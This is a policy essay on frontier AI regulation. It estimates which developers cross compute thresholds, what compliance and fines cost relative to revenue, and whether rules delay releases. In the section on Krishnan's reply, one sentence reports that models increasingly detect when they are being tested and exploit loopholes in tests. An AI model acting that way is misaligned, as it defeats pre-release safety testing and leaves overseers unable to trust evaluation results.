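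They began with the world's total compute for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1 times a year. They got this figure by combining two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. Their data covered only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones, so the medians are more likely too low than too high.

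A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious scenario gave about 10 for 2027, and its aggressive one about 80. It counted training runs, and it treated DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

By that median, around 30 models should be over 10^26 FLOP now, but the public record shows only three. Grok 4 became the third in July 2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet the same summary says frontier training compute is growing roughly fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

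Either growth stopped just as companies were building their largest data centres, or developers stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate training compute. The second is much more likely. Kumar and Manning's starting figure of 30 has held up well, since Epoch AI later listed 33, but nobody outside the companies can yet say whether the predicted growth has happened.

Their totals are also not a count of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that neither Europe nor the United States would regulate a model that its developer trained and offered only in China. Some models that were on the European market before the duties began might not be covered either. Conversely, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model could become responsible for it, and the forecast leaves out such cases.

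### How the revenue test narrows the group

The state laws regulate developers, so a company with five models over 10^26 counts as one covered company. A younger company that trains a model over the threshold but doesn't meet the $500 million revenue test has only the lighter duties.

Few companies are likely to be in that position. A training run on 25,000 chips for 120 days, which just reaches 10^26 FLOP, takes 72 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it costs $144 million, before salaries, experiments and failed attempts. A company with less than $500 million in revenue could pay for that only with investors' money. Some start-ups can raise that much, and the revenue test exempts them from the paperwork while they grow.

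SB 53 does not make developers register, so outsiders must infer who is covered. Anthropic and xAI most clearly meet the compute threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta very probably meet it too, given what they have trained since the list ended. Epoch AI tracks these five as the leading users of AI compute. All five easily pass the revenue test, and xAI would pass it through its parent company, SpaceX, whatever its own sales. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have the revenue and the chips, so each would be covered if it trained a large enough model.

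Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025. Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had issued safety frameworks before the law took effect. Ziosi and co-authors list which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice, so the law's coverage may still change.

Neither test exempts foreign companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei each earn far more than $500 million a year, so they would be covered if they trained a model above 10^26 operations and did business in California. They are not covered now because their models fall below the compute threshold.

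### Where the Chinese models of 2026 stand

Chinese developers often publish more about their training than American ones do, which makes some of their models easier to place. The estimates below apply the formula to pre-training alone:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
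| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 16–33 trillion (assumed) | 1–2 × 10^25 |

Moonshot's announcement does not say how many tokens K3 was trained on, so estimating its training compute means combining an assumed token count with the active parameters listed in the *Kimi K3* model card. K3 passes 10^25 if it was trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than K2 was. With as many tokens as V4-Pro, it would reach about 2.1 × 10^25. To pass 10^26 in pre-training alone, it would need around 160 trillion, nearly five times V4-Pro's total. K3 is therefore very likely above the European threshold once Moonshot's nine teacher models and other later training are counted, and very likely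 below the American one.

Guesses about undisclosed models can be badly off. Before Moonshot released K3's parameters for download, a commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* estimated from the model's design that it had perhaps 65 billion active parameters, but the real number was 60% higher. The same commenter used Anthropic's prices to estimate 650 billion for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5, though another commenter questioned the method. If those figures were right, Opus 4.8 would cross 10^26 with about 26 trillion training tokens and Mythos 5 with about 13 trillion. Both amounts are ordinary compared with those in the table, so the guesses are consistent with leading American models now being over the threshold, but they are too rough to prove it.

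The Qwen and GLM families also appear to fall below the American threshold. According to Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3, the largest Qwen3 model has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5, from February 2026, are 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, or about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both companies have since released newer models, which may be larger.

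A developer can drop below a threshold while its models improve. Z.ai's GLM-5 is far stronger than its GLM-4 from two years earlier, but by these estimates it took about half as much pre-training compute. Z.ai was above the European threshold in 2024 and, counting only pre-training compute, below it in 2026.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an even larger gain. DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with V4-Pro after pre-training, before later training stages, and found that they performed equally well overall. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, while the report lists 8 billion and 16 billion for V4.1-Flash. If DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on a similar amount of data, even the higher figure implies about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and it attributes the gain to better training data as well as the model's design.

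### Do the thresholds let Chinese developers off?

This efficiency raises the serious objection that a threshold burdens only Americans if capable Chinese models stay under it. *DeepSeek-V4* places V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. In Moonshot AI's tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but consistently beat the other models. Both Chinese models compete with American products, but neither comes near 10^26 operations, so California requires Anthropic, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, to publish a safety framework and a transparency report.

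The objection is right about who bears the state duties, but it is much weaker against the European rule. Four Chinese models were over that rule's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and K3 and V4-Pro probably are now too. Whether the EU can make their developers comply is a separate question.

Defenders of the thresholds reply that Chinese developers stay under 10^26 because they are short of chips. Moonshot's launch of K3 gives this claim some support. According to Mowshowitz, the company had so little compute after the launch that it paused new subscriptions to look after existing customers. Such a company is unlikely to have many chips to spare for training a much larger model.

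Chinese developers' choices also suggest that they aren't trying to stay below the thresholds. V4-Pro's pre-training alone used just under 10^25 FLOP, and Europe counts the later stages of training too, so DeepSeek would have left more room if it had wanted to stay under the European threshold. Moonshot more than tripled its active parameters between K2 and K3. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that developers of open models had neglected pre-training compute and would fall further behind unless they caught up.

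Still, scarce chips explain the imbalance but don't remove it. If the duties take an American laboratory three weeks a year, it loses those weeks whatever its rival's reasons for training a smaller model. The exemption is worth little in itself, though. An American company could have it by keeping every new model below 10^26 operations. Instead, xAI trained Grok 4 with about fifty times the compute of V4-Pro's pre-training. Companies that spend on this scale evidently value the extra compute far more than freedom from the rules.

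The imbalance may also shrink. DeepSeek roughly tripled its pre-training compute between V3 and V4-Pro. Moonshot's K3 would need about five times its likely total compute to reach the American threshold. One or two more increases of the size Moonshot has just made could bring its models under SB 53, if it can get the chips. Better algorithms make this less likely, since they let a developer improve its models without training larger ones.

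Lawmakers who want to change the threshold face a trade-off between covering Chinese models and exempting smaller American developers. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover several Chinese companies but also more American ones. Letting it rise with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models small. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But if Grok 4 is taken as the largest run, that threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and every Chinese model with a public compute estimate would fall below it.

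A test of what models can do would avoid this problem because it would apply equally to efficient and expensive models. But it would bind Chinese developers only if someone could make them submit their models. The federal review set up by Trump's June 2026 order judges models by ability, but participation is voluntary, and Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot did not submit K3.

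## What do the duties cost a developer that is covered?

The largest developers can probably comply with all four laws for roughly $10 million to $25 million a year, less than a twentieth of 1% of their revenue. For a company just over the $500 million revenue line, compliance could cost around 2% of revenue. These figures cover staff, outside testers, auditors and lawyers, but not delay and legal caution, which could cost more. Every figure here is an estimate because developers rarely say what they spend on compliance, and the most widely quoted estimate is for a different kind of rule.

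### The one official estimate

The US Commerce Department produced the closest thing to an official cost estimate for a 10^26-operation rule. In September 2024 it proposed reporting requirements for anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months, and for owners of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). Each company would have notified the department every quarter, then had 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model's parameters and how the model performed in safety tests.

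The department estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and commentators have divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours each, which is the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours, about half of one employee's working year.

Industry groups objected that even this estimate was far too low. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. Another trade group, SIIA (2024), said that in its members' experience quarterly reporting took considerably more time. Neither gave its own estimate, although some companies must have known how long the answers took, because the department had sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. Both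 groups asked for reports once or twice a year rather than quarterly, which suggests that the frequency bothered them at least as much as the questions.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a covered company and estimate the hours needed for compliance in the first year. ChatGPT gave 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official projections may be too optimistic, but for this rule two of the three answers are close to the official estimate of 333 hours. The models also had no compliance records to work from, so it is hard to treat the results as more than a gut check, which is what Rinehart calls them.

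He has better evidence that official estimates of paperwork are unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 such estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. So the true figure for the Commerce rule could have been well above or well below 333 hours.

Even the highest of these figures translates to a small cost. At $500 an hour, about five times the lawyers' wage in a California cost study that Rinehart cites, 333 hours would cost $167,000 and 1,140 hours would cost $570,000. Rinehart also quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who guessed the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

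The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump has since repealed that order, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. No company ever had to file a quarterly report, so nobody can compare the 5,000 hours with real experience. The estimate also covered only reporting, not writing a safety framework, testing a model or hiring an auditor.

### Alexander's 1%

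In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander compared the cost of safety testing with the cost of training in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

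People who worked at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He guessed that the next round of safety demands, for outside audits and chip location checks, might add another 1%.

Alexander's estimate of training costs looks too high for 2026. If the largest training run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, as the trend suggests, it would have cost roughly $3.5 billion at $2 per chip-hour. That is a seventh of his lower estimate, and it raises the share spent on testing from 0.1% to 0.7%.

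But a testing team works all year and may test several models, so its cost is better compared with the company's total spending than with the cost of a single training run. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported from a securities filing that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion in three months, or $70 billion a year at that rate. Alexander's $25 million would be less than 0.04% of that.

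The 1% estimate is harder to check because Alexander doesn't explain how the laboratory staff arrived at it. It would be $35 million for a $3.5 billion run and $750 million for a $75 billion one. Most of it is the staff's guess about friction inside the company, so it is weak evidence about the direct cost of compliance.

### Where the 17% comes from

Critics of AI regulation often say that it adds 17% to the cost of an AI system, or that compliance costs up to €400,000. Both figures go back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners carried out in late 2020. The study estimated costs for ordinary business software that would count as high-risk under the proposed AI Act, years before the EU settled on duties for large general-purpose models.

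The researchers imagined an "AI unit", a customised system that cost €170,000 to develop, a price they took from the websites of software and marketing firms. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the minutes for each task and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. The rules on training data, for example, came to about 86 hours, or €2,763. All the requirements together came to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

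That was the cost for a company that had none of the required practices in place. After the researchers accounted for work that companies already did, their estimate for 2025 fell to €18,629, or 11%. They also assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, so most systems would not incur this cost.

Mueller introduced the €400,000 figure in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. He applied it to a small or mid-sized business that deploys a high-risk system. In a reply, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) suggested that he had added the study's top estimate of €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for controlling its work) to the €71,400 a year for maintaining it. A company that already had such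 a system would avoid much of this cost.

The figures kept spreading after both corrections. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, used both figures as evidence that companies have a strong incentive to avoid the Act, and applied the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models". Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, repeated them to argue for automating compliance. In a January 2026 American opinion piece, *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) attributed the 17% to unnamed "industry estimates" and used it to argue against state laws. Their main example was a self-driving start-up that spent $344,000 on compliance for each deployment. The start-up was not a frontier developer, and a compute threshold would not have covered it.

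The 17% figure is based on the assumption that compliance costs rise in proportion to a system's price, so that a €340,000 system counts as two units. That is plausible for business software but not for a frontier model. For a training run of $3.5 billion, it would mean almost $600 million in compliance costs, enough to pay about 1,200 people $500,000 each for a year, and no compute-threshold law requires anything like that amount of work.

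### Estimates for the laws now on the books

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53, Illinois's audits or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models costs a developer. Official analyses tend to cover the government's costs, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules and running CalCompute, which the California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists.

In another simulation, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Rinehart asked leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would spend complying with it. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which he described as effectively one full-time employee. At $500 an hour, that is $535,000 to $1.4 million. The models read the Act before the 2026 amendments replaced most of it with California's wording, so the estimates are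 for a version that never took effect.

The most detailed costing of European duties on large models dates from December 2023. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the European Parliament's draft rules for such models, which it considered the toughest version under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, its estimates were:

| Item | How The Future Society priced it | Cost |
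|---|---|---|
| Extra internal testing | Five staff for just over five months, at San Francisco salaries | €644,000 |
| Outside testing | Interviews and prices in other regulated industries; allows for a failed first test | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | Figures from the EU's 2021 impact assessment | €360,000 |
| Total | | €1.41 million |

The Future Society put the total investment in such a model at €1.99 billion, so compliance came to 0.07% of that. For a model at the European threshold of 10^25, the share rose to 0.42%, because the model is cheaper but some compliance costs stay the same.

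These percentages understate the cost of the rules, because the investment includes the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can use again for its next model. The same compliance bill would be around 1% of the rental cost of a 10^26 run, which is about $144 million. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules at the time, and its estimate included nothing for cybersecurity, which the final Act requires. Its itemised prices are still more useful than the 17% figure, because they at least describe the right kind of model.

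Regulators' fees could add to these costs. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected that a state commission for frontier AI companies, proposed in a ballot measure, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by those companies. If five companies split $50 million equally, each would pay $10 million, far more than any estimate of the paperwork costs. No existing state law creates a body with such broad duties, but New York charges developers a share of its regulator's costs.

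### A worked example

The table shows what a year of compliance costs two companies with all the duties in the four laws in force, as they will be from 2028. The larger is Anthropic, with annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The smaller is an imaginary company with revenue of $501 million.

| Item | Anthropic | Company with $501 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and compliance staff, at $500,000 each | 20 people: $10.0 million | 8 people: $4.0 million |
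| Outside testing, at $1 million per model | 4 models: $4.0 million | 1 model: $1.0 million |
| Independent audit | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Legal work and filings, at $500 an hour | 11,240 hours: $5.6 million | 11,240 hours: $5.6 million |
| Total | $21.6 million | $11.6 million |
| Share of yearly revenue | 0.03% | 2.3% |

The prices in the table are deliberately high. The salary is above that of the best-paid testing job The Future Society found in 2023, and the price of outside testing is more than twice what The Future Society allowed for it. For legal hours, the table uses the top of Rinehart's range for New York and counts it four times, once for each law. The staff size is a guess, and so is the audit price, since nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law. But if Anthropic's audit cost ten times as much, its total would still be 0.06% of revenue. The table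 leaves out regulators' fees. Adding a $10 million fee would bring the table's total for Anthropic to about $32 million, or 0.05% of revenue.

Anthropic earns $21.6 million in under three hours. The smaller company's compliance costs are large enough to affect its decisions. They come to $11.6 million, about 8% of the cost of the cheapest training run that would bring it under the American laws. Nearly half of the $11.6 million is legal work, which is barely less for a small company because it has to work through the same laws as a large one.

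Because of the revenue test, a company with $499 million in revenue would escape nearly all the American costs, though not the European ones. New York's original bill would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, whatever their revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that was thought to be training large models without earning anything. A company like that would have had to pay for compliance entirely from its investors' money.

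### What developers would have spent anyway

The totals in the table are gross costs. Competition is affected by the marginal cost, which is lower for the largest developers because they all had safety policies before SB 53 took effect. Even when the industry group SIIA complained about the Commerce rule, it assumed companies were already doing this work, and asked the department to let them explain how their frontier safety frameworks were evolving.

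If Anthropic would have done three-quarters of the testing and safety work in the table without any law, the remaining quarter costs $3.5 million. The audit is a new expense and adds $2 million. The legal work should take less time than the table allows, because New York and Illinois copied so much of California's text. If those two states each take a quarter as many hours as California, the legal bill falls to $3.5 million. The laws then add about $9 million a year to Anthropic's costs, or 0.013% of its revenue.

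The smaller company probably has less testing and safety work already in place. If it would have done half of the required work anyway, the duties add about $7 million to its costs, or 1.4% of revenue.

Not all lawyers agree that the second and third state laws add so little. Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls New York's version another unique state standard and points to its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A company can meet both deadlines by preparing every report within 72 hours, so the shorter deadline adds less cost than it might seem to. Different requirements for what the reports contain would cost more, and New York's regulator has the power to impose them.

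People disagreed in the same way about the European figures. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended his estimate by saying it included the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". The Commission is right about established companies, but not about a new company that has to build such a system because of the law.

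Subtracting the cost of developers' voluntary policies can understate the cost of the legal duties. Companies may have written some of those policies because they expected legislation, in which case the prospect of regulation caused part of the cost. Voluntary policies are also easy to drop. A developer under pressure from a rival could shorten its tests or rewrite its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish a framework and follow it. The duty may cost almost nothing in most years, but it could cost much more in the year when the company would most like to abandon its policy.

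### Fines compared with revenue

For the largest developers, the maximum fines under the state laws are even smaller than the cost of complying:

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $68 billion | Share of $501 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.0015% | 0.2% |
| New York and Illinois | $3 million for each later violation | 0.004% | 0.6% |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | About 3% |

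Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. If it cared only about money and expected to be fined just once or twice a year, breaking the state laws would be cheaper than obeying them. But fines for multiple violations can add up, and a company caught breaking its own safety promises might lose customers or provoke a stricter law. SB 1047's fines would have been a much greater threat because they rose with the cost of training. For a $3.5 billion training run, they could have reached $350 million for a first violation and more than $1 billion for a later one.

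The Commerce Department's rule carried a smaller fine than any of these, but failing to report could also mean up to a year in prison (Mayer Brown, 2024).

Europe's fines are the only ones in force that could hurt a company of Anthropic's size. A fine of 3 percent of $68 billion would be about $2 billion, more than 90 times the yearly compliance cost in the worked example. A developer facing a fine that large has good reason to spend more on lawyers and testing than the law requires.

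## Could delay and legal caution cost more than the paperwork?

Delay could easily cost a frontier developer more than compliance work does. Complying with all four laws might cost Anthropic $21.6 million a year, while its operating costs are about $70 billion a year, or $190 million a day. Even if a delay wasted only a tenth of that spending, a little over one day of delay a year would cost as much as compliance. But a day or two would barely change a lead of several months. The rules would have to delay releases by weeks to threaten the lead, and there is no good public evidence yet that a compute threshold has delayed any release.

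### Krishnan's reply to Alexander

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, the essayist Rohit Krishnan argues that the hidden costs are larger. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. He argues that adding up what testers cost works only if their work is separate from everyone else's, which it never is in a real organisation. Testers need time from the engineers who built the model, for example, and a worrying result sends the model back for changes. Krishnan calls this "coordination friction" and says it slows the cycle of trying something, learning from it and trying again. He thinks the speed of that cycle matters a great deal, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves.

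The friction could also grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Krishnan is right that the burden on companies goes beyond the price of testers, but Alexander's 1% already included some friction and delay. Krishnan also believes that much safety work is ordinary engineering, which a company has to do anyway to make its product work properly. The friction from that work would exist without any law, so it isn't part of the burden the law adds.

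His point about talent is more speculative. He doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom laboratories want to hire would welcome more compliance. A reader replied under the essay that the strong researchers they knew generally wanted AI built with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or universities. Neither offered data. The same state laws cover all the largest American laboratories, so a researcher who dislikes those laws can't escape them by moving from one to another. A researcher who left for an exempt start-up would usually still be working in the United States.

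Krishnan left open whether safety rules would lose the United States the race. He thought the answer depended on how fast AI improves, how durable the American advantage in computing power is, and how much a given rule slows work down. Every month matters if the race is close and AI systems improve themselves, but the rules would barely weaken the American position if its advantage in computing power lasts. He also wrote that most of the regulations then under discussion did not yet seem likely to turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI".

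### Facebook's 2,000 lawyers

Krishnan's main example of friction is Facebook's legal department. He estimates that it has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, but says the strain on the business is far greater than that share.

They might. If the department slows the other 78,000 employees by 1%, Facebook loses the work of 780 people, well below the department's own headcount. At 5%, it loses the work of 3,900, nearly twice the headcount. The loss exceeds the headcount once the slowdown passes about 2.6%. Krishnan doesn't estimate the actual slowdown, so his example shows only how friction could exceed direct costs.

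He adds that the department has doubled since before the Covid pandemic, but most of that growth kept pace with the company's. Facebook had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019, and the legal share of the workforce has since risen from roughly 2.2% to 2.5%.

Facebook's lawyers also handle contracts, patents, employment disputes and antitrust cases, and Krishnan accepts that the company presumably thinks they prevent enough trouble to be worth the slowdown. The threshold duties would occupy a much smaller group, 20 people in the worked example for Anthropic. If a laboratory with 5,000 staff lost a week of everyone's work each year, that would equal losing about 100 employees. To cause that loss, each of the 20 would have to take up the full time of five colleagues, which seems high for writing frameworks and reports. Waiting is a bigger danger, because one missing signature can hold up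 a launch without taking much of anyone's time.

### Do safety rules keep tightening?

Krishnan's last objection is that rules ratchet up, because a sensible safeguard creates a bureaucracy, which then expands. He points to American financial regulation after 2008, aviation security after the September 11 attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration.

The short history of frontier AI laws is mixed. Illinois went further than California, but CSIS records that the most demanding state proposals failed while milder ones passed. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final text. A Michigan bill would also require outside evaluation but is not close to passing. The U.S. Commerce Department's reporting rule never took effect.

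Both of Krishnan's dated examples followed disasters, so a serious AI accident might do more to tighten the rules than the existing laws do. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes stricter proposals that would make laboratories deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for internal research. This would directly delay the next generation of models, which none of the current state duties is designed to do. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, was unconvinced and thought such proposals might struggle to become law, but he accepted short delays to finish safety testing as a reasonable compromise.

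### Which laws the patchwork argument concerns

Business groups often argue that conflicting state laws slow American AI down. Most of their examples have nothing to do with training compute:

| Rule cited as a burden | What it regulates | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (SB 205) | Discrimination in automated decisions | Krishnan; Crenshaw and Richards (2025); Richardson and Tanenblatt |
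| California privacy agency's rules on algorithms | Automated decisions about consumers | Crenshaw and Richards |
| New York City's audits for hiring tools | Bias in recruitment software | Richardson and Tanenblatt |
| Washington's HB 1205 | Deepfakes and digital likenesses | Krishnan |
| Utah's SB 332 | Telling users that a chatbot is AI | Krishnan |
| California's AB 2013 | Disclosure of training data, at any model size | Krishnan |

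The largest numbers in this debate come from the US Chamber of Commerce, where Crenshaw and Richards work or have worked. They warn that a productivity loss like the one projected for Colorado could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less output nationwide by 2030. The estimate assumes that Colorado's requirements apply across the country, and it covers the effect on businesses that use AI, not how quickly OpenAI or Google can train a model. The compute thresholds cover the large technology companies, and Richardson and Tanenblatt write that conflicting state laws are a manageable cost of doing business for those companies.

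An article in Lawfare makes a version of the argument that does apply to frontier developers. It argues that one state's training requirements would bind the whole country, because a laboratory can't train one model for California and another for Texas. Farmers, by contrast, could in theory follow California's rules on raising pigs only for the pigs sold there. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development while adversaries marshalled their own resources.

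This is a good argument against states telling laboratories how to train their models, but the three laws mostly require companies to write, publish and follow their own precautions. A company can usually satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that fears of a patchwork don't match reality because state frontier laws have in effect become national standards. Londono (2026) disagrees in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calling a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and arguing that any federal framework for frontier AI should override state law.

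Federal law could usefully keep state rules from diverging later, but it would not remove the larger mismatch between American and European rules. CSIS notes that the European rules cover risks that no state frontier law does, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A framework written for California may therefore need substantial additions to comply with EU rules, whatever Congress decides.

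### Legal uncertainty and European launches

A company that doesn't know how a regulator will interpret a law may postpone a product that would have been legal. Europe's threshold duties give companies some reason to wait. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and impose fines since August 2026. Anthropic could face a maximum fine of $2 billion, so removing even a 1% chance of that fine would be worth $20 million, about as much as a year of compliance costs. Removing the same chance of California's $1 million fine would be worth only $10,000, so the state laws give lawyers much less reason to recommend waiting.

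The best evidence that uncertainty causes delays comes from a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal (2025) argues that contradictory interpretations across member states, not the regulation itself, lead companies to halt deployments.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* supports Krishnan's general point about legal uncertainty, although its evidence comes from privacy law. The research centre examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The EU and UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the researchers attribute the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law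 applies to language models.

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The most common problem was data protection, especially rules on training with personal data. Meta was the most affected, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. Another nine cases had mainly non-regulatory causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

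GovAI found "no strong evidence" that the AI Act had delayed anything. But its data included only ten months in which the duties on general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. The researchers caution that enforcement could create barriers in future, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The best-known individual cases also point to other laws:

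- Apple said in June 2026 that its new Siri AI would not reach iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, as Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports. European users would still get the assistant on Mac computers. A rule about the underlying model would have affected the Mac as well.
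- Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived in the EU 18 months after their American launch, and Google's AI Overviews arrived nine months late, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta also left Europe out of the launch of its Llama 4 models in 2025.
- In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, Meta's to the GDPR and OpenAI's to the AI Act.

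Of these cases, only OpenAI's is linked to the AI Act, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until nine months later. OpenAI may have been preparing for them or worrying about another part of the Act, but it had no duty based on a compute threshold to fulfil at the time. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies commonly cite the AI Act when they hold products back. Still, no covered company appears to have publicly blamed such a duty for a late release. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company may not want to antagonise its regulator, although Apple was willing to blame the Digital Markets Act by name.

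The most dramatic losses of access in 2026 came from Washington. GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU or UK from January to May. In June, the federal order against foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably exclude only foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the early release of its own new model to the United States. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

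### Did releases slow down after the rules began?

Releases became more frequent after the European duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted flagship models from seven laboratories. They released 24 in 2025, one every 14 days on average, and 23 in the first half of 2026, about one every eight days. Two of the seven, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese, so the count is an imperfect measure of releases by covered companies.

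OpenAI's releases sped up too. It launched five numbered GPT models in 2025, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2, an average of one every 73 days. By April 23, 2026, it had launched three more (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), an average of one every 38 days that year.

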